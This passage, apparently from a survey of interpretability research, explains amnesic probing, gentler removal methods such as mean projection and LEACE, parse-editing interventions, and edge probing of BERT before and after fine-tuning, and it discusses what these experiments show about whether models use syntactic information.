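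A comparison across models can't show what happens inside any one of them, so Agarwal and colleagues go too far when they say that their finding pre-empts the question of whether models use the probed representations. All 32 models might use syntactic trees and represent them well enough for BLiMP, and their probe scores might differ only because a linear map fits some models' vectors better than others. The probes also recover trees rather than span labels, so the study doesn't show whether edge-probing scores would predict BLiMP accuracy any better.

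A probe can also do better than the model's output. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a linear probe to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They used the vector for the last token in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On BLiMP and two other English benchmarks, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' own probabilities did. The probe's scores and the models' probabilities were only weakly correlated on BLiMP (0.23 to 0.31).

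The probe's success is a reason not to treat sentence probability as a complete measure of what a model encodes about grammar. It doesn't show that the models ignore grammaticality, because a model has to give a common but ungrammatical sentence a fairly high probability to predict real text well. The experiment didn't alter the vectors to test whether the models use the information.

### Removing a property

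Amnesic probing, the method of Elazar and colleagues, tests for use directly by removing a property from the vectors and measuring how much worse the model predicts words. The steps are:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on from every vector.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and repeat, until the probe does no more than a point better than always guessing the most common label.
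4. Pass the altered vectors to the step that turns them into word predictions, and measure the accuracy.

If w is a direction of length 1, removing it from a vector h gives

h′ = h − (w · h)w.

Removing the part of h = (3, 4) that lies along w = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). The first number is now 0 for every word, so a linear probe that relied on it can no longer tell words apart. Repeating the removal matters because a model may encode the same property in several directions, and a single probe may use only some of them.

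Removing directions can also damage unrelated information, so Elazar and colleagues used two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. If this hurts predictions just as much, the original drop is no evidence that the property matters. The second puts the property back by attaching the correct label to each altered vector and retraining the prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the missing label can account for the loss. (They call this a selectivity control, but it is unrelated to the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang measure with random labels.)

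The table shows the smaller BERT's results at predicting hidden words. Before any removal, it got 57.0% of the words right in the data for the first three properties and 57.7% in the data for the others.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Words right, random removal | Words right, targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 71.2 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
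| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 78.3 | 675 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 84.4 | 240 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Entity types | 90.7 | 95 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 52 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

The clearest result is for the 12 part-of-speech tags. Removing them lowers performance by over 20 points, compared with about two for random removal. Phrase boundaries are decodable but apparently unused at this point. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85.5% accuracy, far above the 59.3% from guessing, yet removing that information lowers performance by less than one point.

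The dependency result is uninformative here because the procedure removed 820 directions from vectors of only 768 numbers. This left nothing to predict from, and random removal did exactly as much damage. In a second version, BERT could see the word it had to predict. Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, while random removal lowered it to 12.3%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information matters for word prediction, but the evidence is weak because both removals eliminated most of the model's accuracy and the results differed by only five points.

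Across the six properties in that second version, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase boundaries alone show that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that removal will have an effect.

The part-of-speech result also has a less interesting explanation. These vectors come from the last layer, just before BERT predicts a word, so they must distinguish likely words from unlikely ones. If a vector makes "and" more likely than "rotate", a probe can use that difference to identify the word as a conjunction, even if the model has no separate category of conjunctions. In that case, removing part-of-speech information also removes some information about which word it is.

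The errors fit both explanations. After removal, BERT predicted "rotate" where it had predicted "and", and "final" where it had predicted "a". Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Knowing the part of speech narrows the choice far more for a conjunction than for a noun, because English has few conjunctions and thousands of nouns.

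Elazar and colleagues therefore removed properties from earlier layers too, then ran the remaining layers. For hidden words, removing the part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, while removing phrase boundaries did more damage in the middle layers than at the top. This suggests that BERT uses phrase boundaries before the last layer. For visible words, removing the part of speech did the most damage at layer 11, which doesn't fit the idea that part-of-speech processing happens in the early layers.

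However, BERT can rebuild information that researchers remove. When they removed part-of-speech information about visible words from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it. An early removal may therefore have a small effect only because later layers restored the information.

### Gentler ways to remove information

The original removal method often removes far more than the target. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the experiments with two methods that remove less. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average vector of all the other words to the average vector of the words with that label. With 12 tags, it removes 12 directions, while the original method needed 240. LEACE removes the same number of directions as mean projection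 and is proven to leave no linear information about the label.

The table gives the percentage of hidden words that BERT still predicted correctly, first after random removal and then after targeted removal. Before any removal, the figure was again 57.0%.

| Property removed | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 9.2 / 17.0 | 56.7 / 44.6 | 56.5 / 48.2 |
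| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 4.7 / 13.9 | 56.7 / 34.2 | 56.6 / 37.6 |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 54.3 / 33.3 | 56.9 / 48.6 | 56.7 / 50.4 |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal on two of the three properties, so the method failed its own control. With the gentler methods, random removal did almost nothing, while targeted removal reduced performance by 7 to 23 points. This is much better evidence that BERT's word predictions rely on dependency labels. The original method also greatly overestimated the effect of removing the 12 tags, at 24 points compared with 8 or less for the gentler methods.

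The random control is imperfect, though, because it matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the change to the vectors. After mean projection removed dependency labels, the average cosine similarity between the old and new vectors was 0.81, where 1 means that they point the same way. After random removal it was 0.97. The targeted directions evidently account for more of each vector than random ones do, so some of the extra damage may come from the bigger change. A stricter control would remove directions that are unrelated to the label but change the vectors by the same amount.

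Related properties are also hard to separate. A word whose dependency label is "determiner" nearly always has "determiner" as its part of speech, so removing one label removes much of the other. Returning the correct labels doesn't solve this. With the gentler methods, accuracy on hidden words rose above its original level, to between 64% and 67%, because the correct label of a hidden word is a strong hint about the word. That hint could also make up for other lost information. A fairer comparison would be with the accuracy of intact vectors that have the same labels attached.

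### Changing the parse

Removing information can show that a prediction depends on it, but not whether the model uses it as grammar requires. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) tested this by changing the parse of ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both of them falling, and "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause.

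In the first reading, "boy" and "dog" are directly linked in the dependency tree. In the second, they are three links apart, through "saw" and "falling". A structural probe on BERT's vectors predicts such distances, so it can also guide an edit. Write z for the sentence's vectors at one layer, f for the probe and s′ for the parse that the researchers want. Starting with z′ = z, they repeat the step

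z′ ← z′ − η ∇L(f(z′), s′),

where the loss L measures how far the probe's prediction is from s′, the gradient ∇L shows how each number in z′ affects that loss, and η sets the size of the step. Training a probe changes its weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the vectors change. The remaining layers then process z′ and predict the missing word.

With a version of the larger BERT, edits towards the "were" reading made plural verbs more likely, and at many layers the effect of an edit depended on the target parse. Results were similar for a second set of sentences, such as "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran". The missing word could be "she" if the dog scratched the vet, or an adverb such as "immediately" if the vet is the one who ran. The edits shifted the predictions towards the kind of word that fits the target parse.

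Edits guided by distance probes worked, and they worked better when the probe had two or three layers than when it was linear. Edits guided by probes for a word's depth in the tree had little effect, although those probes also scored well. Control tasks favour simple probes, but these results suggest that the simplest probe isn't always the best choice for finding information that the model uses.

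The researchers also tested a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions. One item paired the sentence "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge" with the question "Who was desperate?" The edits changed the tree that the probe recovered, as intended, but had no consistent effect on the answer. This could mean that the model doesn't use the syntax in its vectors.

*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) offered another explanation. A vector may contain two copies of the same syntactic information, with the probe learning from one and the later layers using the other. An edit guided by the probe then changes only the first copy, so the output stays the same and the model appears not to use syntax.

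They found evidence of such duplication. In the smaller BERT, the first half of a vector held an estimated 2.2 nats of information about a word's depth in the tree (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the second half held 2.6. The whole vector held only 2.7, so nearly all the information in the first half was also in the second.

To solve this, they switched off a random part of the probe's input at each training step, which forces the probe to draw on every copy. Edits made with these dropout probes had larger effects, and even those made with depth probes shifted BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. Edits also affected some fine-tuned models, and adding syntactic information to the vectors improved a question-answering model's performance. The earlier negative result was therefore at least partly due to the probe.

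Positive results also need careful interpretation. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* warns that an intervention might activate a dormant pathway, which the model doesn't normally use. An edited vector may be unlike any that the model produces by itself, and the later layers' response to it may then be weak evidence of how they handle ordinary text. Using only valid parses of ambiguous sentences reduces this risk, since the model should sometimes represent those parses anyway. Checking that the edited vectors resemble natural ones would also help.

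### Interventions since 2025

Recent experiments have also found that a component can track syntax closely without controlling the output. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 that usually attend from a verb to its subject. They used 48 sentence openings such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" fits the flower and "made" fits the bed. In this example, they forced the heads to attend only to "bed".

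They measured how far the model still treated the flower as the subject. Let P be the probability of "blooming" when the only choices are "blooming" and "made". Their score is

σ = (P − P_bed) / (P_flower − P_bed),

where P_bed and P_flower are the same probability after "The bed is" and "The flower is". A score of 1 means that the model continues the sentence as if the flower were the only noun, and 0 means the same for the bed.

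The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72 after the intervention, so the heads have some influence but don't determine the subject. By this measure, redirecting them didn't have a reliably larger effect than redirecting four random heads, though a second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, did show a larger effect. Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the network may carry the same information, or that the heads mattered earlier in training and are now left over. GPT-2 is old and small, and the test used only 48 sentences of one type, so the result isn't conclusive. But it is a good reason not to assume that BERT relies on the head in which Denning and colleagues found semantic roles.

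A model may use only some of the information its vectors encode. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, 2026) studied verb bias, the tendency of a verb to occur with one sentence structure rather than another. Some verbs, for instance, occur more often in structures like "gave the cook the soup" than in ones like "gave the soup to the cook". Editing the direction for verb bias in vectors from large language models systematically shifted which structure the models preferred. The vectors also encoded an error signal that could in theory drive learning from examples in the prompt, but the models didn't use it when producing sentences.

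An intervention is evidence of use only if researchers measure its effect on the model's behaviour. When Chen and Chin replaced the main verb's vector in their test of phases, they measured the effect on a probe's predicted distances. This leaves open whether those distances affect the words the model predicts.

None of these experiments edits a span label. An equivalent test for edge probing would change the vectors for "the waiter" until a probe labelled the waiter as the patient instead of the agent, then check whether the model answered "Who spilled the soup?" differently.

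### Edge probing after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a task that requires some linguistic property might make its vectors encode that property more clearly. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) ran the edge-probing suite on the smaller BERT before and after fine-tuning it on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and dependency parsing. The table shows the original F1 and the change after fine-tuning on each task.

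| What the probe labels | Original F1 | Inference | Question answering | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Constituents | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Dependencies | 95.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Entities | 96.2 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Semantic roles | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Proto-roles | 84.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
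| Relations | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

Most changes are small, but a few clearly exceed the variation of about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning on question answering lowered the score for semantic roles by 2.9 points, which is surprising because the questions are often about who did what. A BERT with random weights scored 15 points lower on roles than the original, so the fine-tuned model kept most of the information.

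If a probe still finds linguistic information after fine-tuning, that doesn't show that the model uses it. Merchant and colleagues point to earlier findings that models fine-tuned for natural language inference often rely on shortcuts, such as how many words two sentences share. They suggest that the vectors may still contain linguistic information that the model doesn't use to make its final prediction. The probes could also draw on all of BERT's layers, and fine-tuning on natural language inference and question answering mainly changed the top ones. A probe could therefore score well by relying on lower layers that had hardly changed.

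Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021), in *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, instead probed the top layer, joined to a low one, and again found little change after training on four question-answering datasets. They also trained BERT on questions with random phrases as answers. On one dataset, this model's question-answering F1 was 7.4, compared with 81.9 after normal training, but its coreference probe score was only 2.3 points lower. A model can therefore do very badly at its task and still contain most of the information that probes look for.

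They then chose questions meant to require coreference. One passage names a hitman, Frankie Bono, and later says that "he goes to purchase a revolver". To give the buyer's first name, a reader has to connect "he" with Frankie. The researchers removed questions that a simple rule could answer and those that a model could still answer after random strings replaced the pronouns. On the remaining questions, a fully fine-tuned BERT scored 38.4, and a model with a frozen BERT and a trained answer layer scored 6.8. The two models' coreference probe scores were almost the same, at 83.1 and 81.7.

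Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did improve the encoding of coreference and that a flaw in the probing data hid the improvement. Most of the test pairs are not coreferent, so a probe can score well by labelling most pairs as not coreferent. When they scored the two kinds of pair separately, the best fine-tuned encoder was 13.3 points more accurate than the original BERT on coreferent pairs and 1.2 points less accurate on the rest. Some of the gain on coreferent pairs may come from the probe labelling more pairs as coreferent, but overall accuracy also rose by 1.9 points.

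The scores may also have stayed stable because fine-tuning mainly taught BERT to use coreference information to find answers. BERT already encoded a good deal of this information before it saw any questions, and a probe that measures only what is decodable would miss a change in how the model uses it. Amnesic probing could test this explanation by removing coreference information from both encoders. If fine-tuning had taught BERT to use coreference, removal should hurt the fine-tuned model's answers most on the questions that need it.
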